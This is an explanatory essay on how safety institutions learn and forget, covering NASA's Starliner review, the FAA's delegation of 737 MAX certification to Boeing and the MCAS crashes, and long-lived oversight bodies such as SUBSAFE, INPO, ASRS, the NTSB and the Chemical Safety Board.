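Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, about 9% of which failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the odds that its next launch would fail. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

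An organisation that retained 89% of what it had learned each year would lose half of it in about six years and have 14% left after 17 years, the time between *Challenger* and *Columbia* (0.89^17 ≈ 0.14). This is only an illustration, because the 89% is an average over many organisations, and NASA did not forget everything at the same speed.

In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai gives the example of the *Atlantis* foam strike, which NASA hardly investigated because the mission had succeeded.

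However, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the standard statistical method in this field, which they say Madsen and Desai used, can find learning where there is none. For example, a rocket that fails at random 1% of the time and never improves will accumulate successes until it fails, so each failure comes when its number of past successes is at its highest since the previous failure. A regression fitted to this record will tend to show that successes make failure more likely. To balance that, it will show that failures make the next failure less likely.

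Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts of this kind, with the true chance of failure fixed at 1%. Each failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points. In such simulations, about half the results looked statistically significant, when only 5% should have done so by luck. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, and Madsen and Desai's additional controls may have reduced the problem. Even so, the 89% figure is too uncertain to use as a measured rate of forgetting.

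In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used *Challenger* and *Columbia* to develop a theory that organisations swing between safety and other goals, and that serious errors push them back towards safety. They then tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. The effect then faded, and likely reasons include staff turnover, new executives, reorganisation and a long period without errors.

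The theory fits NASA well, as we would expect, since NASA's accidents helped to inspire it. Patents and trials show what a company is working on but don't measure whether its drugs are safer. A company may run more trials after an error because regulators demand them, and stop when the regulators are satisfied, without having forgotten anything. *Driven to Distraction*, a later study, describes the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting. The case histories are better evidence than these statistics that NASA forgot what it had learned.

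### Starliner and Artemis

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and operated for NASA. Some of its thrusters failed on the way, as some had on an uncrewed test flight in 2022. NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days but kept the capsule in orbit for 93, then brought it back empty. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

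Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reported in early 2025 that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had praised NASA's handling of the Starliner mission. NASA judged itself much more harshly on 19 February 2026, when it published an independent investigation. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, sent the whole workforce a letter about the investigation, a step that NASASpaceflight (2026) presents as part of his effort to be more open. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the investigators' finding of "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns". Isaacman said the most troubling failure was not in the hardware. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the same class as the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

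These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Bringing Starliner home empty was a cautious decision, but NASA may still have been wrong to put a crew aboard in the first place. NASA also investigated the flight even though nobody died, which it had barely done after the *Atlantis* foam strike. But it took about 20 months to put the flight in its most serious class of incident. In December 2025 the safety panel had recommended that NASA reconsider how it handles such incidents, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*.

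The panel is also worried about Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. At the same December meeting, it asked NASA to reconsider its plan for the landing. It had warned in its 2023 report that Artemis III, which NASA then planned as the first landing, would attempt too many things for the first time.

Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the panel praised the preparations for Artemis II, a crewed flight without a landing, in its annual report of 25 February 2026. But the panel also warned about the loss of staff, unstable budgets and the way NASA buys spaceflight. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960. NASA also increasingly pays companies for a service instead of owning the spacecraft, which makes it less clear who is responsible for safety. It risks losing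 the experienced engineers it needs to check what those companies tell it.

Isaacman welcomed the criticism, saying that "independent assessments like this will make NASA better". The panel still cannot make NASA act on its advice, and it had to repeat its warning about the Moon landing two years after first giving it.

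## How did the aviation regulator come to rely on the manufacturer it oversaw?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check a whole aircraft itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Their share grew until Boeing's staff did most of the checking on Boeing's planes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, largely because of software that the FAA had misunderstood when it approved the plane. More than 20 years earlier, Congress had weakened the FAA's duty to promote aviation, so a dual mandate explains only a little of what went wrong.

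### What Congress changed in 1996

In the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, Congress told the FAA both to make flying safe and to promote, encourage and develop it, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators for shipment without making them safe, and they started a fire in the hold. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and the head of the FAA, David Hinson, insisted afterwards that the airline was safe. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one member recalled that Hinson had repeated this on 11 June, a week before ValuJet had to stop flying. The member asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the airline six months earlier if it wasn't safe.

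Peña asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate. In the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, Congress removed the word "promoting" and put safety first among the FAA's aims, but still told the agency to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. Some edits were tiny, such as inserting "safety of" before "air commerce" in one section's title, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety*. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they meant only to address any public impression of a conflict, not to change how the FAA was organised or what it did.

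This was much weaker than the nuclear separation of 1974, because at the FAA the same people went on doing the same work.

### Letting the company check itself

An airliner needs two main approvals. The FAA issues a type certificate when the manufacturer has shown that the design meets FAA rules. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The manufacturer's own employees can do much of the checking for both.

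The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years. At first it appointed individual engineers, either consultants or company employees. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme under which it authorises a whole company. The company then chooses, pays and supervises the employees who act for the FAA. In 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the scheme had greatly reduced the FAA's say over who did this work.

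The practical case for delegation is strong. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And* puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at at least 40,000. Boeing's engineers also know their own planes better than any official could. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The delegates have to apply the FAA's standards, whereas AI developers that assess their own models mostly write their own standards.

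Safety also improved under delegation. Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges* counts 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths on U.S. airlines in fiscal years 1994 to 1996. From 2010 to 2018, they had one passenger death.

This shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safe. The FAA was already delegating in the bad years of the 1990s, and better cockpit warnings, confidential reporting by pilots and independent accident investigation also improved safety. The figures also cover only American airlines, so they exclude the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes. Both planes belonged to foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

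### Twenty-four engineers and 1,500 delegates

The fullest account of the MAX is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Some of its language is partisan, but it is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

According to an international review that the FAA commissioned, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including only 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, more than 60 for each engineer, and the engineers also had other work. Boeing's procedures also limited when delegates could talk to the FAA directly.

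The delegates were under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's oversight had also become shallow. In 2015 the inspector general reported that FAA staff often found minor faults, such as paperwork errors, instead of problems that could bring down a plane. In February 2017 three unions warned that the FAA planned to cut its engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60% and rely more on audits afterwards. The unions thought these audits would probably miss unsafe designs.

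The FAA was still responsible for making sure that new designs were safe, but it was losing the ability to judge them. This was decay, even though the agency had introduced the delegation scheme openly, through a published rule.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that approval instead of seeking a new one. The FAA therefore had to review only the changes and the parts of the plane they affected. This saves work when the changes are separate from the rest of the plane.

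The most important change was the larger engines. Their size and position made the plane handle differently from older 737s when its nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. To determine when to do this, MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

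Boeing had an early warning in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator after MCAS switched on by mistake. He judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them did.

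In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed with the plan. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 planes on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

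In December 2015 a delegate asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds, because the plane did not meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. The redesign raised the most that MCAS could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor was still wrong afterwards, MCAS could move the stabilizer again by the same amount.

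Boeing made MCAS more powerful in a redesign but did not repeat its earlier analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The project's chief engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the committee's staff he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

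After a test flight that June, a delegate raised concerns about bad sensor readings, but colleagues dismissed the concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot repeatedly countering MCAS could over time end up in "a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing's share rose from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, about a third, to 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too. It certified the plane in March 2017. An audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

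### Fifteen more crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled against it. The same thing had happened on the plane's previous flight, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in his report, so the next crew did not know about it.

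In November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. The draft named MCAS, but the FAA deleted the name before issuing the order.

In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix the software, there would be as many as 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

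An official could still honestly have thought that waiting a few months was a small risk, because the estimate covered the fleet's whole lifetime, which could be decades. If the crashes were spread evenly over 45 years, there would be one every three years, and about an 8% chance of one in the next three months. The chance at the time would have been lower, because Boeing had not yet built most of the planes.

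It was still a poor decision. Even one fatal crash every three years was a terrible rate for a single model, when all American airlines together had lost one passenger in nearly a decade. The estimate was also uncertain, and a MAX had already crashed within 17 months of the model's first commercial flight. The FAA said it did not have the data to justify grounding the plane. This put the burden of proof on the people who thought the plane was dangerous, as NASA had done before *Challenger*'s last launch.

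On 10 March 2019, less than three months after the estimate, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### Was it delegation or design?

Allowing Boeing to certify its own plane, which many people blamed for the crashes, was only part of the cause. Boeing also designed MCAS, and the FAA itself made some of the worst decisions.

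| Decision | Who made it | The part delegation played |
|---|---|---|
| To let MCAS act on one sensor | Boeing | A delegate questioned it, but only inside Boeing |
| To present MCAS as part of an older system | Boeing | A delegate agreed |
| To strengthen MCAS without a new failure analysis | Boeing | The FAA had left the safety documents to Boeing |
| To leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA, at Boeing's request | Little, since FAA officials decided this themselves |
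| To keep the MAX flying after the first crash | The FAA | None |

Boeing's design decisions were the main cause of the crashes. If MCAS had compared two sensors and stopped when they disagreed, both planes would probably have landed safely, however little the FAA checked. Delegation mattered because it removed a good chance to catch the mistake. Boeing's delegates asked nearly the right questions in 2015 and 2016, and an FAA engineer who had heard them could have demanded answers.

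FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, as they did over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, so having more engineers at the FAA would not have been enough.

The committee's staff called all this regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof that the industry deliberately steered policy, and only part of the evidence meets it. Boeing mostly kept the FAA ignorant about MCAS rather than steering it, and officials who don't know what they are approving have not taken the company's side. The managers' decision to overrule the specialists is a better example of capture, because the managers knew about the danger and acted at Boeing's urging.

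Delegation may still work. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the system in January 2020 and recommended improving it rather than scrapping it. The FAA has so few engineers that this was probably the only realistic choice. But delegates can replace the FAA's own engineers only if they are free to report problems to the agency.

### The reform Act of 2020

Congress tried to give them that freedom in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers a company picks as delegates and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with a delegate's work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without the pilot, and the FAA may not delegate its review of a critical new feature until it has checked the company's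 assumptions about how pilots will react.

These rules address what went wrong on the MAX. Under them, Boeing would have had to disclose the redesign of MCAS, and a delegate worried about the sensor would have had someone at the FAA to call.

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. Congress gave planes already under review two years to be certified, but two new versions of the MAX missed the deadline. In December 2022 Congress let them go ahead without the system, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. This compromise was defensible, because pilots can also make mistakes when they switch between different cockpits.

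The FAA changed more slowly than the law. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, during the review meant to make the MAX safe again, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general concluded in February 2021 that "much work remains". *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021) adds that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's delegates and was short of engineers.

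### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about 16,000 feet above Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the panel were empty.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that the plug was missing four bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. Boeing had no record of the removal, so nobody knew that the plug needed an inspection. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

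The FAA's penalties had been too small to force such changes. In 2015 the agency settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. In 2018 Boeing made $12 million in gross profit about every five hours.

The door plug failure was unrelated to MCAS, and it happened on a plane that the FAA's own inspectors had approved. The FAA had taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in November 2019 and had approved every one itself since then, so the failure wasn't simply one of delegation. The FAA still depended on Boeing for information as much as before, because an inspector looking at a finished plane can't see bolts behind a wall panel and has to rely on the factory's records.

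After the blowout, the FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates in a way that made retaliation harder but not impossible.

### Boeing signs for its own planes again

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from certifying finished 787s in February 2022, after a series of production defects. In August 2023 FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing for both the 737 and the 787, but the door-plug accident ended the attempt. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind it. Problems on the 737 were increasing, and the case for restoring Boeing's authority over the 787 rested on three inspections.

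The FAA was more careful the next time it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for its own planes. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months the two had produced "comparable production quality findings". Since 20 July, Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors saw planes from the same factories at about the same time. If Boeing's delegates had been much more lenient, the two sets of findings should have differed. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the two, and the FAA published no figures with its announcement. Both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same defects, as they probably would have with the bolts.

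The better argument for the decision is that it frees FAA inspectors to look at planes while workers are building them. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors would spend more time finding risks earlier in production, when someone could have noticed the missing bolts. The benefit depends on the FAA keeping those inspectors in the factories instead of cutting their jobs once the paperwork is gone.

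The change covers only finished planes, so Boeing still cannot approve a new model's design on its own. In May 2025, the FAA extended Boeing's wider authority to use delegates by three years, and it will have to decide in 2028 whether to renew it again.

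## Which safety institutions have kept working for decades, and why?

Three American arrangements have kept finding and correcting dangers for about fifty years or more: the Navy's submarine safety programme, an inspectorate that nuclear power companies run for themselves, and a pair of bodies that collect pilots' reports and investigate crashes. All three separate the people who look for danger from those who set schedules or punish mistakes. This separation probably explains part of their success, but they also had favourable conditions. Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the crash investigators, yet the board has spent much of the past decade fighting closure.

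### How the Navy certifies a submarine

USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. According to Rear Admiral Thomas Eccles's *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (2008), the most probable cause was a burst seawater pipe that flooded the engine room. Before the dive, the shipyard had checked 145 of the boat's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. It sent the boat to sea with most of the other joints unchecked.

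The Navy started its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, that December. In *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*, Eccles (2013) gives its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can control and recover from flooding. SUBSAFE does not cover the reactor, weapons, fires or navigation, which others handle. This narrow scope makes it practical to enforce all of the program's strict rules.

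For each critical part, the shipyard must keep a record of what the metal is, who did the work and what the tests found. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the part as unproven, however good it looks. Anyone who later opens a certified system must write down what they disturbed and prove it again. Since 1969, each submarine has also needed regular inspections to keep its permission to dive to full depth.

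Three groups share authority over a submarine. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule, engineers set the technical requirements, and a separate safety office audits the shipyards and the boats. The manager can choose only among options that the engineers accept. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was then responsible for the technical requirements, described the system to Congress after the *Columbia* accident (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The person who wants to go to sea has to prove that the boat is safe, whereas at NASA before *Challenger*'s last launch, those who opposed launching had to prove that it was unsafe.

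Every year the Navy tells the people who work on submarines how *Thresher* was lost. A welder who has heard this knows why the paperwork for a pipe joint matters, whereas the ski lift's new manager had nobody to tell him what the soft brake pads were for.

### Submarine losses before and after

The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963, and has lost one since.

| What happened | 1915–1963 | Since 1963 |
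|---|---|---|
| Collision | 7 | 0 |
| Flooding or another failure on a dive | 7 | 0 |
| Grounding | 1 | 0 |
| Fire | 1 | 0 |
| Cause still disputed | 0 | 1 |

The Naval Sea Systems Command points out that no submarine certified under SUBSAFE has ever been lost. That record does not include USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* had not been certified because the Navy, within five years of losing *Thresher*, had postponed some of the boat's SUBSAFE work to keep it in service.

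SUBSAFE also doesn't explain the absence of collisions, since it does not cover navigation. Older submarines spent much of their time on the surface, where ships could ram them, while nuclear submarines stay under water for weeks. The fair comparison is with the seven boats that failed on a dive, or one every seven years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about nine more by now. The chance of losing one or none would have been about one in 800, so luck is a poor explanation.

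Better submarines are a more serious rival explanation for the American record. Britain's navy has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, though it has a much smaller fleet. But the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000, so modern boats still need good standards to be safe. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit for that American record, though nobody can say how much.

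Its dependence on documents is also a weakness. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. Prosecutors counted at least 240 batches with false results, about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. The audits missed this for three decades, and it was discovered only when a colleague noticed suspicious test results. No hull is known to have failed, but the Navy had to spend money checking the affected boats.

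### Inspectors from rival companies

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the companies that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends around 20 people, including some who work at other companies' plants, to each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators at work, review maintenance records and give the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

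A low INPO rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers. Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations, and that those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The industry's own insurance company also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

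NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that it is odd for the industry to oversee INPO while also giving it the authority to press individual members to change. The companies accepted this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all, which is why Joseph Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees thinks INPO worked because it created a community with shared standards, in which managers were ashamed to let the others down.

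Jack Devanney, who advocates cheaper nuclear power, attributes INPO's lasting success to money instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners have to help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant, which he calls a "suicide pact". He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The need for insurance probably does keep companies from leaving INPO. But in 1979 an owner's share of another company's accident was limited to $5 million per reactor, far less than a plant cost, so owners had more to fear from a public that might want every reactor closed.

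Plants improved after INPO began its work. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 1990 the figure was fewer than two, and it is now less than one. These shutdowns are a reasonable measure of how well a plant is run, because each one starts with something going wrong. The country's reactors also produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

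INPO was one of several causes. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a new reason to keep plants running. High output is also a weak sign of safety, since Davis-Besse's owner kept its reactor running while acid corroded its lid. INPO's inspectors visited that plant but did not prevent the damage.

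### What secrecy costs

INPO's inspectors learn more because their reports are private. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that his crew skips a step if newspapers won't report it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO reports from the public, partly because the industry might otherwise stop giving them to the agency.

But people who live near a plant can't find out its rating, and researchers can't check whether low ratings predict trouble. If INPO started giving generous ratings to keep its members happy, outsiders would find it very hard to tell. INPO's good reputation therefore rests largely on the word of the industry and the few officials who see the reports.

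Peer pressure also has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive soon left. INPO had understood the problem early, but the company needed pressure from a public regulator with the power to close the plant before it would act.

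The NRC can also lean too heavily on INPO. After Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for nuclear workers, it mostly relied on INPO's training programme instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1990. A few weeks later, two members of Congress asked for the review that became GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety for other governments to examine.

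### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had taken permission to begin their approach as permission to descend at once. Six weeks earlier, according to Aviation Safety, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. AOPA's *Secret is safe* adds that United had told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

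The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish pilots who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could take away their licences, so in August the FAA agreed to let NASA receive the reports. NASA had experts on human error and no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for it. According to AOPA, James Dow, then the FAA's acting head, won a "significant bureaucratic battle" to secure the pilots' immunity.

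ASRS protects pilots in two ways. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report, after calling the reporter if they have questions, and replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can record a violation but normally waives the penalty, provided the pilot reported within 10 days, did not break the rule on purpose and has had no violation in the past five years.

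In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity over the protests of pilots' groups, but pilots kept reporting. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total since 1976 at more than two million. This shows that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't show whether flying is getting safer, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

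### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. Instead of ordering the changes, the FAA made an informal agreement with the manufacturer, which asked airlines to modify their planes. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew open on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

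The National Transportation Safety Board left the Transportation Department in spring 1975, under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It still can't order changes. But it publishes its findings, and the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days, so officials who reject one have to explain why in public. The board says more than 80% of its recommendations have led to action.

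The board can't make rules, which also helps it find out what happened, because an airline has less to fear from its questions than from the FAA's. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board and ASRS therefore get information that people might hide from a regulator. They publish much of it, which makes it harder for the FAA to ignore a danger.

Even with these reporting systems, the FAA has sometimes failed to act on warnings. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, an American captain complained to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that the plane's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA left the plane in service, and a second one crashed four months after the first. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation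 Safety Board then found that the FAA already had records of 85 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other near the airport, but had not moved the helicopter route.

The board's independence also depends on the president, who by law may dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, and the White House did not at first give a reason.

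### Slow change, few operators and a common fear

None of these bodies has to sell anything or meet a schedule, and each collects information that a boss or a regulator might not hear. They also have routines that continue even when there has been no accident, such as the Navy's yearly training and INPO's regular visits. But their powers are very different. The Navy's engineers can keep a submarine in port, INPO can mostly embarrass people, and ASRS and the NTSB can only inform them. INPO, ASRS and the NTSB rely on a public regulator to issue orders based on their warnings.

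NASA's history suggests that a well-designed reporting system is not enough. In 1987, after the loss of *Challenger*, NASA set up a confidential reporting system for its own workers, modelled on the one it ran for pilots. In 2003, the engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing still did not press their case with the manager who had cancelled the request. A reporting system can protect people from punishment, but it is a slow way to get a manager's decision overruled during a 16-day flight.

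The technologies also changed slowly. Most American reactors use designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Navy builds the same class of submarine for decades, so a lesson from one boat applies to many others. The MAX crashes fit this explanation, because MCAS was new and pilots could not report problems with it when they did not know it existed.

Having few operators helps too. The Navy is a single organisation, and INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it. Chief executives can shame one another in a group that small. The number of operators explains much less about why ASRS has kept working, since it takes reports from anyone involved in flying.

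The most important reason may be that companies fear one firm's accident would hurt them all. Nuclear companies thought a second Three Mile Island could put them all out of business, and airlines lose passengers when people stop trusting planes. This fear gives each firm a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But these institutions are easy to study because they survived. Others with the same features may have closed without being studied, so what the survivors share can't prove what kept them going.

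### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board is a better test, because it has much the same design as the NTSB in a very different industry. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates chemical accidents, publishes the causes and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's.

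The White House has asked Congress to close the board six times since 2017, most recently in April 2026, according to Safety+Health. The White House says the board duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. There is some overlap, since all three may visit the same accident. But in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), former OSHA official Jordan Barab says the regulators mainly look for broken rules, while the board can also find causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance.

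An investigator inside the EPA would also find it harder to criticise the EPA's rules. In 2026 the board called the government's plan to loosen the rules on preventing chemical accidents "a significant step backwards". A board that answered to the officials behind the plan would probably have kept quiet.

Congress has refused every request to close the Chemical Safety Board. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the bill giving the board $14 million for 2026 passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. That spring, a House subcommittee proposed cutting the next year's budget to $8.2 million. On 26 May, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Eight days later, the full committee restored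 the $14 million. Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, proposed the amendment that restored it, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

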